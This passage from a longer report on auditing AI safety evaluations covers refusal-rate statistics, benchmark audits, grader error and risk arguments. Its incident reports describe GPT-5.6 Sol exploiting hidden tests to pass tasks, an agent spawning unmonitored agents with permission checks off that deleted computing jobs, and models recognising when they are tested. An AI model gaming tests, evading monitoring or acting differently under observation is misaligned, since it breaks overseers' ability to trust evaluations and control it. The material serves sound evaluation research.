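Refusals are too short to reach the time limit, but recipes are long and can exceed it. Of the 2,000 requests, the model refused 1,940 and began to answer 60, and 50 of those 60 answers ran out of time. Only ten harmful answers therefore reached the grader, and the developer published 1,990 refusals out of 2,000, a rate of 99.5% when the true rate is 97%.

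The reviewer first fixes the versions of the code, the requests, the grader's instructions, the grading model and the model under test. The log should name the model that answered, although that name is weak proof of which model ran. The reviewer then reruns a sample of perhaps 100 requests. In this case the rerun agrees with the published figure because the same code repeats the mistake. Rerunning can reveal settings that nobody wrote down, but it is a poor way to find a bug that is still in the code.

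A better test is to replace the model with dummies whose correct score the reviewer already knows. A dummy that always refuses should score 100%, and one that always returns a canned harmful answer should score 0%. Both get the correct score here, because canned answers arrive instantly and never time out. A third dummy returns only blanks. The harness should report 2,000 errors, but it reports a 100% refusal rate, so the reviewer finds the bug within minutes.

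For a coding test, the reviewer would run a known correct solution, which should pass, and an agent that changes nothing, which should fail. These runs take little effort and would have exposed faults in well-known tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) offers a checklist for tests of AI agents and reports that one such test, TAU-bench, counted empty responses as successes.

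Next, people grade a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample needs to cover more than the ten failures, because all 50 mistakes are among the 1,990 supposed refusals. If the reviewer draws 200 of those at random, about five will be blank. Once the reviewer knows how often the grader errs in each direction, they can correct the figure statistically.

Human verdicts also need a baseline. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to judge solutions to SWE-bench problems. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written reference solutions, all of which pass the automatic grader. METR therefore measured the models' acceptance rates against 68% rather than 100%, to avoid blaming the models for rejections that human programmers also receive.

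The reviewer also reads transcripts, partly to find problems that nobody thought to count. Sorting them from shortest to longest helps, since in this example it would put all 50 blank responses at the top. Finally, the reviewer reconciles the logs with the published table. The 2,000 requests should produce 2,000 results, and somebody should be able to account for any that are missing.

The developer might propose excluding the blanks. That leaves 1,940 refusals out of 1,950 answers, which still rounds to 99.5%. The figure would be wrong even though the bug had been fixed. Somebody has to rerun the 50 requests with a longer time limit to get the correct figure, and the count of harmful answers then rises from 10 to 60.

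### What audits of coding and mathematics tests found

The most thorough public audits of this kind examine tests of ability. OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three to a problem, and discarded the bad ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of 138 problems in the benchmark that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

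They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details the problem did not mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a program that did the same job under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the problem did not describe. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults.

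The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model kept failing them, and broken problems are more common in that group. The figure amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. This is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated in a review that called the error rate "relatively low". (Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".) The true share could also be higher than 16%, because OpenAI did not audit the problems its model reliably solved, where one would expect to find tests that let bad solutions pass.

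OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Overly strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but the two errors may not cancel out. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

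The next day, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* challenged the recommendation. Its author had used Claude to help audit 100 randomly chosen problems, and often found tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one problem, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the benchmark's creators had copied tests from a period when the software itself was wrong, so a correct solution would fail. Someone else replied that they had audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable.

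OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the estimate is probably too low.

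By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and leaked answers may explain more. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch prevents this copying by deleting the history.

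Mathematics has had the same trouble. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The total rose after people checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, published on 12 June, reports errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, says that scores rose on the corrected set while the rankings stayed much the same.

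Some of these audits deserve more trust than others. OpenAI was judging a test it had put together itself, and because it sells coding models, it stood to gain from retiring a test on which progress had slowed. However, it published worked examples that anyone can check. Epoch was also judging its own work, with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. But its finding is fairly credible, because an organisation has little reason to invent errors in 42% of its own test. The evidence on SWE-bench Pro is the strongest, because several reviewers with different interests examined it separately and found similar faults. One of them was Datacurve, and Noqta reports that its check suggests about a third of attempts got the wrong grade. However, Datacurve makes a rival test and used a language model as the judge.

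### What carries over to safety tests

OpenAI tracks coding ability partly to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent a model's safety case.

The connection is closest where a safety claim is a claim about ability, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen". Tests of dangerous ability work the same way as coding tests and have the same faults. But while a coding test that rejects correct solutions makes a good product look worse than it is, the same fault in a test of dangerous ability makes a dangerous model look safe. A developer that reads low scores as reassurance should want to know how many of the failed problems could be solved at all.

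Refusal tests differ more because they depend on judgement. Two biologists may disagree about whether an answer gives dangerous help, whereas a programmer can run code to see whether it works. The reviewer also has no equivalent of the reference solution, only sample answers that experts have agreed are harmful or harmless.

Developers also have more reason to look for errors in failures than in passes. When a model fails a coding problem that it seems to have solved, its developers want to know why, and OpenAI's first audit began with such failures. In a refusal test, staff will look hard at the ten harmful answers. If they decide that four were harmless, the rate rises to 99.7%. That correction may be sound, but nobody has checked the 1,990 refusals as closely. After a few rounds of this, every correction will have moved the figure in the developer's favour. An outside reviewer is therefore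 most useful checking the passes.

Errors are harder to find when a test set is private. The LessWrong audit could appear a day after OpenAI's recommendation because the tasks were public. Epoch keeps all but 12 of the FrontierMath problems private to stop models from learning the answers, and the errors remained until Epoch looked for them. Volunteers cannot check a private list of dangerous requests either, so its errors remain until the developer finds them or gives access to someone who does.

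### The flag that switched off Anthropic's classifiers

Reviewers can examine the code of safeguards in the same way. Developers commonly claim that classifiers, separate models that screen conversations, block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its blocking classifiers had not covered one large group of users for eleven months.

Anthropic released its first models with these safeguards in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often not well enough to screen out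 the people the classifiers were meant to stop.

The cause was a single software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who looked for alerts from these platforms would have found none, whether or not anyone had misused them.

A reviewer could have read all the classifiers' code without noticing this, since nothing in the reported cause suggests a fault there. A refusal test on the public product would not have revealed it either, because the classifiers were running on that product. A configuration review has to begin by listing every route people or programs can use to reach the model: the public website, the API, the contractors' platforms and internal tools. For each route, the reviewer asks which safeguards should apply and looks for any setting that can turn them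 off. The reviewer then checks who can change that setting, where it is currently switched on, and what else it switches off.

The reviewer then checks the answers by experiment. The reviewer can send a harmless marked message, which the classifier has instructions to block, along every route and confirm that it was blocked and recorded each time. The reviewer can also compare the number of exchanges the model handled with the number the classifier screened. On the feedback platforms, those numbers would have differed by millions. A suspicious reviewer might also have asked why there were no alerts from a platform where some contractors were assigned to try to get dangerous answers.

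After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent through the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the search covered the transcripts Anthropic had retained. In its review of this chapter, SecureBio could ask how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation.

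Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that other gaps of the same kind might exist, and it revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this the right thing to worry about, and the rest of the report supports him. It describes several other mistakes in code and settings:

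- Anthropic built a set of training examples to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. Because of a bug in the weighting, the training also taught the model to behave badly.
- Filters that should have kept transcripts of a deceptive model out of the training data had the wrong configuration for several generations of models, and nobody noticed.
- An employee's AI agent followed old instructions and started further agents with their permission checks turned off, outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out when one of the agents deleted a large number of computing jobs.

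None of these made the software crash. People quickly notice a crash, but a filter that lets everything through can look like one with nothing to catch, so someone has to test it. Sampling rates also need checking, because a company can truthfully say "We monitor internal use" at almost any rate. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic of which it monitored 0.2%. Anthropic expanded this monitoring in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

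### What reading the code cannot reveal

A reviewer could understand every line of the harness, the safeguards and the training software and still not know whether the model would refuse the next dangerous request. Programmers specify what ordinary software should do in each case, but a language model's behaviour depends on weights learned in training. The code that runs the model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and it would look much the same whether the model was harmless or dangerous.

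Somebody reading the code could have seen that, because of a weighting bug, Anthropic was training a model on examples of bad behaviour, but not how much harm this had done. To learn that, Anthropic had to test the model, and it found that the model was roughly twice as likely as an earlier one at a similar stage to continue a harmful answer that testers had begun for it. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from before the mistake.

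Anthropic found that software errors had exposed the chain of thought to the scoring process in some of its training. It estimated that the errors affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. A code reviewer can help establish these percentages, but not whether the model learned to write more innocent-looking reasoning as a result.

The limit applies to classifiers too, because they are models. A reviewer can establish from the configuration and logs that a classifier screened a particular message, but can find out how many dangerous messages it catches only by sending it some, including cleverly disguised ones.

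## Checking the figure: calculation, uncertainty and meaning

Sending test messages to a model or classifier gives the reviewer a count, such as ten harmful answers to 2,000 requests. Suppose that this time the harness worked properly, storing 2,000 complete answers, and the grader marked ten as harmful, so the model refused 99.5%. That figure describes the test exactly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates this description from the conclusions people usually want to draw from it, about requests nobody has tried or about whether the system is safe. Those conclusions need much more support than a correct calculation.

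### What counts as a failure

The developer first has to say which answers count as failures. A model may refuse outright, give the whole recipe, or give half of it with several warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic graders, had people score answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and treated 3 and above as harmful. A 3 meant some relevant information with significant caveats or gaps. A developer that treated only 4 and above as harmful would count every 3 as a refusal, and its refusal rate would rise without any change in the model.

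The number of attempts also matters, because a determined person who gets a refusal will ask again. If one model has a 0.5% chance of answering each request on every try, someone who sends the same request 100 times has a 39% chance of getting at least one answer. If another model always answers ten of 2,000 requests and always refuses the rest, repeating a request makes no difference. Both models would score about 99.5% on a test that tries each request once.

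Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts on a model while raising its randomness setting. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the chances of success for individual prompts became far more varied. A one-try rate is therefore a poor guide to how often persistent users would succeed, and it can't sensibly be compared with another developer's best-of-100 rate.

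The failure rate also depends on which requests are counted. Suppose a filter blocked 1,500 of the 2,000 requests before they reached the model, and the model failed on ten of the remaining 500. The failure rate is then 0.5% for the whole product but 2% for the model alone. The 2% figure applies if the weights are stolen, because a thief can run the model without the filter.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a real system card that reported four failures in 328 prompts. This gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt. But the testers had taken five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of failed responses. Nobody could therefore calculate the failure rate per response, which matters because customers receive individual responses.

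The developer must make a similar choice about missing answers. If 40 of the 2,000 requests produced no answer, the failure rate is 0.5% when the developer counts them as refusals, 0.51% when it drops them, and 2.5% when it counts them as failures. Until someone reruns those requests, the developer should publish the range.

METR (2026) faced the same choice, with much larger consequences, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need, which METR records or estimates. The time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own, as METR (2026) explained in January. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it packaged exploits in its trial submissions to reveal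 the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| What METR does with cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

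Each row is defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it hasn't shown that it can't, and cheating of this kind takes skill. METR's standard method gives the lowest figure, so it would best suit a developer that wanted to argue that its model was not very capable.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, basing this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

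### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with a clear definition, the ten failures are only the grader's verdicts. Two numbers describe how accurate those are. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader marks as harmful, and specificity is the share of real refusals that it passes as refusals. The rate it reports combines the harmful answers it caught with the refusals it wrongly flagged:

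observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which also works for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

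Suppose the grader catches half of all harmful answers and passes 99.9% of refusals. The true failure rate is then (0.005 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.004 / 0.499, or about 0.8%, so the model refused about 99.2% of the time. In whole numbers, the model gave 16 harmful answers. The grader caught eight of them, missed the other eight and wrongly flagged two refusals, so it flagged ten answers in total.

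The result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 99.5% instead of 99.9%, false alarms alone would produce about ten flags, and the corrected rate would fall to zero. A person can read all ten flagged answers to see which are false alarms. Missed answers are harder to find. With eight of them among 1,990 supposed refusals, a random sample of 200 has a 43% chance of containing none. The reviewer would have to read more than 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

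Real graders can be much worse than this one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into complying. Its grader combines several automatic judges and had the best balance of errors of the combinations tried, but it still missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At the second rate, a model that never failed would appear to fail about 38% of the time. The paper warns against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise, and the benchmark grades each system by comparison with a fixed reference.

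*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four automatic graders with 6,642 human labels and reports that their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. This result probably exaggerates the problem for plain refusals, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. But a refusal test that includes jailbreaks will produce many similarly difficult answers.

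*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes the opposite fault. Its judge, which graded AI agents that handle transactions, caught about one failure in five. If a grader like this reports no failures, the correction has no reported failures to adjust, and only human checks can show what the true rate might be. Asking the same grader repeatedly helps very little, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. For one test set, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

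The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, based on a calibration set of answers that both people and the grader have judged. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that includes this extra uncertainty. Suppose people judged 100 answers to be harmful and 1,000 to be refusals, and the grader flagged 50 of the harmful answers and one of the refusals. If the grader then flags ten answers to 2,000 requests, their formula gives an interval of 0 to about 1.7% for the true failure rate.

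Judging 1,100 answers by hand takes time that outside evaluators may not have. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A developer could save work by reusing the calibration from its previous model. Lee and colleagues show that this can work if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that it can mislead when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology exam questions, one grader scored 0.38 on this measure for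 answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Reusing the calibration could reverse the order of the two models, with apparently high confidence. The same danger applies to MLCommons's comparisons with a reference system, though a shared grading method removes errors that all systems have in common.

A developer should publish the raw figure along with the corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits, presents the raw figure as the main result and uses the correction to show how much grader error might matter.

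### How much 2,000 requests are worth

Testers rarely think up 2,000 separate requests. Suppose this developer wrote 200 scenarios and ten wordings of each. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine tell the reviewer less than nine new scenarios would. Statisticians measure the overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is about 0 if two wordings of the same scenario are no more alike in their results than any other two requests, and 1 if all ten wordings always get the same result. From this they calculate a design effect, where m is the number of wordings per scenario:

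design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is therefore 2,000 / 5.5, or about 364 independent requests.

If the 2,000 were independent, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small proportions, would put the failure rate between 0.27% and 0.92%. With 364, the interval is 0.13% to 1.9%. Using 364 in Lee and colleagues' formula as well, to allow for grader error, widens it to between 0 and about 3.8%. The true refusal rate behind a measured 99.5% could then be as low as about 96.2%.

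These numbers are rough because, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out, putting an effective sample size into formulas meant for independent trials is only an approximation. With the full data, reviewers can get better estimates. They can repeatedly draw whole scenarios at random, with all their wordings, and see how much the rate varies, or they can fit a statistical model that gives each request its own difficulty, in line with advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how such models can separate the sources of variation in a score.

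A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI systems name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, and even that reduced the 2,400 answers to the equivalent of 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on maintaining industrial equipment, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. Its effective size is therefore around 130 questions, which raises the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

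Adding more wordings of each scenario would not raise the effective number of requests much, because one scenario can never count as more than 1/ρ independent requests, which here is two. If the developer wrote 100 wordings of each scenario instead of ten, it would have 20,000 requests, but their effective number would rise only from 364 to 396.

The reviewer should also check which scenarios the ten failures came from, because the overall figure is 99.5% however they are distributed. If they came from ten different scenarios, results for different wordings of the same scenario are nearly independent, and the 2,000 requests provide almost as much information as 2,000 independent tests. If all ten came from one scenario, the model failed every request on one subject out of 200. That is easier to fix but perhaps more alarming, since anyone who asks about that subject gets an answer.

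### Ruling out very rare failures

Suppose the next model gets through 2,000 independent requests without a failure. The developer can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 2,000 such trials, the developer can claim a failure rate below 0.15%, or about 1 in 667. To support "under 1 in 100,000", which a healthcare AI company advertised before the Texas attorney general investigated it, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. With a single failure, it would need about 474,000.

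Those trials have to be independent. If results for different wordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent of 300,000 independent trials would take at least 150,000 different scenarios, however many wordings the developer wrote for each. A grader that catches only half of the harmful answers would double the number of trials needed. At 99.9% specificity, it would also wrongly flag about 300 of 300,000 refusals, and people would have to read those before reporting that the run had no failures. Few developers could run a test this large on dangerous requests, so a claim about very rare failures needs evidence beyond a refusal test, such as records of real use.

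The calculation also treats each request as a random draw, but attackers look for requests that work. Once someone finds one, they can send it repeatedly and post it for others. Even a true rate of 1 in 100,000 on random requests gives little protection against a person who already knows a request that works.

### Choosing the best of several figures

The analysis so far applies if the ten failures came from a single planned test. The figure deserves less trust if the developer could choose it from several results, even if none were falsified. If the true failure rate is 0.8%, a run of 2,000 independent requests produces 16 failures on average and has about an 8% chance of producing ten or fewer. If the developer makes five runs, each with new requests, and publishes the best, the chance of reporting ten or fewer rises to about a third.

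Other choices can have the same effect. Many graders give each answer a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the score above which an answer counts as harmful, as well as the scenarios, the system prompt and when testing stops. A team that makes these choices after seeing the results can, in good faith, pick the option that makes its model look better every time. The usual remedy is to write the choices down before the test and report every run. An outside reviewer can also write new scenarios that the developer has never seen, or recalculate the figure under each reasonable choice and publish the range of results.

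In March 2026 METR (2026) did this to its own measure after finding a mistake in it. METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR's code had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow and raised the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

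METR then tried other defensible choices. Different curve shapes lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out tasks that anyone can look up online lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a handful of tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this assumed a better performance than the real one, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks.

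Most of these alternatives gave results within METR's published intervals, but the intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. METR thinks the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. METR (2026) also had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest.

The correction lowered widely quoted figures, and METR published it along with the alternatives. That is a reason to trust METR more, but not to treat its figures as accurate to the nearest hour. A developer that has never corrected a safety figure may have been lucky enough to make no errors, or it may not have checked for them.

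### Does the test measure refusal?

A figure can be calculated correctly, with accurate uncertainty intervals, and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would agree on every answer, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after, and a larger sample cannot make up for a lack of it.

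*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that 445 language model benchmarks measure what they claim to. The Oxford-led project began with 46,114 papers from six major conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts read the ones that qualified. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment tests often had this problem, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" means. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their test measured what they claimed, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

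The experts relied on their own judgement, and when two of them read the same paper they agreed only moderately. The review also covers academic papers, not the private tests behind system cards. Developers may do better with those tests, but outsiders can't tell, and the tests don't go through peer review as conference papers do.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of tests that share a name. If two tests both measure refusal, models that do well on one should generally do well on the other, while tests of different properties should agree less. The study applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and dropped eight of the benchmarks because of problems with their scores. Tests of abilities such as reasoning agreed well with one another, but tests of refusal often agreed weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly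 unrelated or opposite orders.

Benchmarks that used the same kind of scoring tended to agree more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests that used free-form answers and an AI grader. Picking the safe option from a list is apparently a different skill from turning down a request.

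The paper's clearest example is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A typical question mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. In the paper's results, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A developer could therefore report that a new model was less biased when it had only become better at reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish.

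Weak agreement between refusal tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad. One may concentrate on weapons and another on insults, and a model could refuse more requests about weapons than about insults. Desai and colleagues make this point. But if refusal is several properties, a developer that publishes one overall rate has to explain which of them it measured, and a reader shouldn't assume that a model scoring 99.5% on one test will score similarly on another.

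A reviewer can also test for overcaution. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on dangerous requests, and in Desai and colleagues' data, models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The reviewer should ask for a second figure, the refusal rate on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to store bleach safely. If the model refuses 40% of those as well, the 99.5% mostly reflects refusals triggered by certain words, and someone who avoids those words may get a different answer.

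### Models that recognise a test

A refusal test also loses validity if the model can tell that it is being tested, as Anthropic's models sometimes can. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its environment, but METR did not publish how often this happened. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching.

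Without a measured recognition rate for the model in question, a reviewer can at least work out how much it would matter. Suppose the model recognises a share r of the test requests and always refuses those, and treats the others as it would treat real ones. All ten failures then come from the requests it took to be real, and

failure rate in real use = observed rate / (1 − r)

If the model recognises half of the requests, the rate rises from 0.5% to 1%. If it recognises 80%, only 400 requests tested its ordinary behaviour, and the rate is 2.5%. If it recognises 95%, the rate is 10%. If it recognises every request, the test provides no information about real use.

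A reviewer can estimate r by counting how often the raw chain of thought mentions a test and comparing the failure rates with and without such mentions. This gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The reviewer can also build requests from real conversations, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that researchers have fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot settle this and that evaluators would need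 deep access to a company's internal systems. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the refusal test alone whether a rise from 99.5% to 100% is good or bad news.

### What a checked figure supports

If the figure passes these checks, the developer can claim only that a particular version of the model, with its production filters on, gave harmful answers to about 0.8% of 2,000 requests, after correction for grader error. The requests were ten English wordings each of 200 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons, with one attempt per wording. For similar scenarios, the data are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.8%. Human grading of all 2,000 answers could narrow this range, and testing more scenarios could narrow it further.

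The claim covers requests like those in the test, sent in the same way to the same system, and it depends on the model having behaved in the test as it does in ordinary use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state such conditions in their findings, and a finding to lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. If the developer changes the filter after the test, someone has to check whether the figure still applies. The test provides no failure rate for jailbreaks invented later.

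## Reviewing a developer's whole risk argument

A corrected failure rate, with all its conditions, might take up one paragraph of a risk report. Anthropic's August 2026 report has 186 pages by rud.is' count, and Anthropic rates each of the four threats it covers in a word or two, such as "low". Such a rating could be wrong even if every figure behind it is correct, because it also depends on how Anthropic reasons from the figures to the rating.

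### From a measurement to "the risk is low"

Suppose a developer worries that its model might quietly do poor work when employees use it for safety research. Anthropic considered this possibility in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026. Simplified, its argument went like this:

1. In simulated scenarios and in records of real use, staff found no sign that the model had dangerous aims.
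2. The model could not have hidden such aims from those tests, so it probably has none.
3. Even if it had some, it isn't capable enough to do great harm while the company's security and monitoring are in place.
4. Poor safety research therefore adds little to the risk of a catastrophe, and so do seven other routes, such as corrupting the training data of later models.
5. Those eight routes cover what matters, so the overall risk is very low.

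Staff observed only what the first step describes and inferred the rest. A reviewer can accept the observation but reject the inference, and can also ask whether there is a ninth route.

Judging the combined strength of several weak arguments is harder. In its August report, Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments for this, which concern earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports a conclusion of "unlikely" at most.

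Combining several arguments against hidden misalignment is legitimate if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose the first argument leaves a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of three others cuts the odds to a quarter. The odds fall to 1 to 256, or about 0.4%. But if the last three rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may count as only one argument, which leaves odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. These risks call for very different precautions, though both might be called "unlikely". A reviewer therefore looks for assumptions that several arguments share, such as that the model didn't recognise the tests.

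The reviewer also needs to know what the company withholds from the public. When METR reviews a report with redactions, it compares the full and public versions and asks what kind of material the company removed, whether the stated reason is true, whether the company's interest outweighs the public's, and whether the missing passages matter to any of METR's disagreements. The last question is the most useful to readers, because they can accept a redaction if someone trustworthy has read the missing text and found nothing that would change the conclusion.

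### The 2025 pilot

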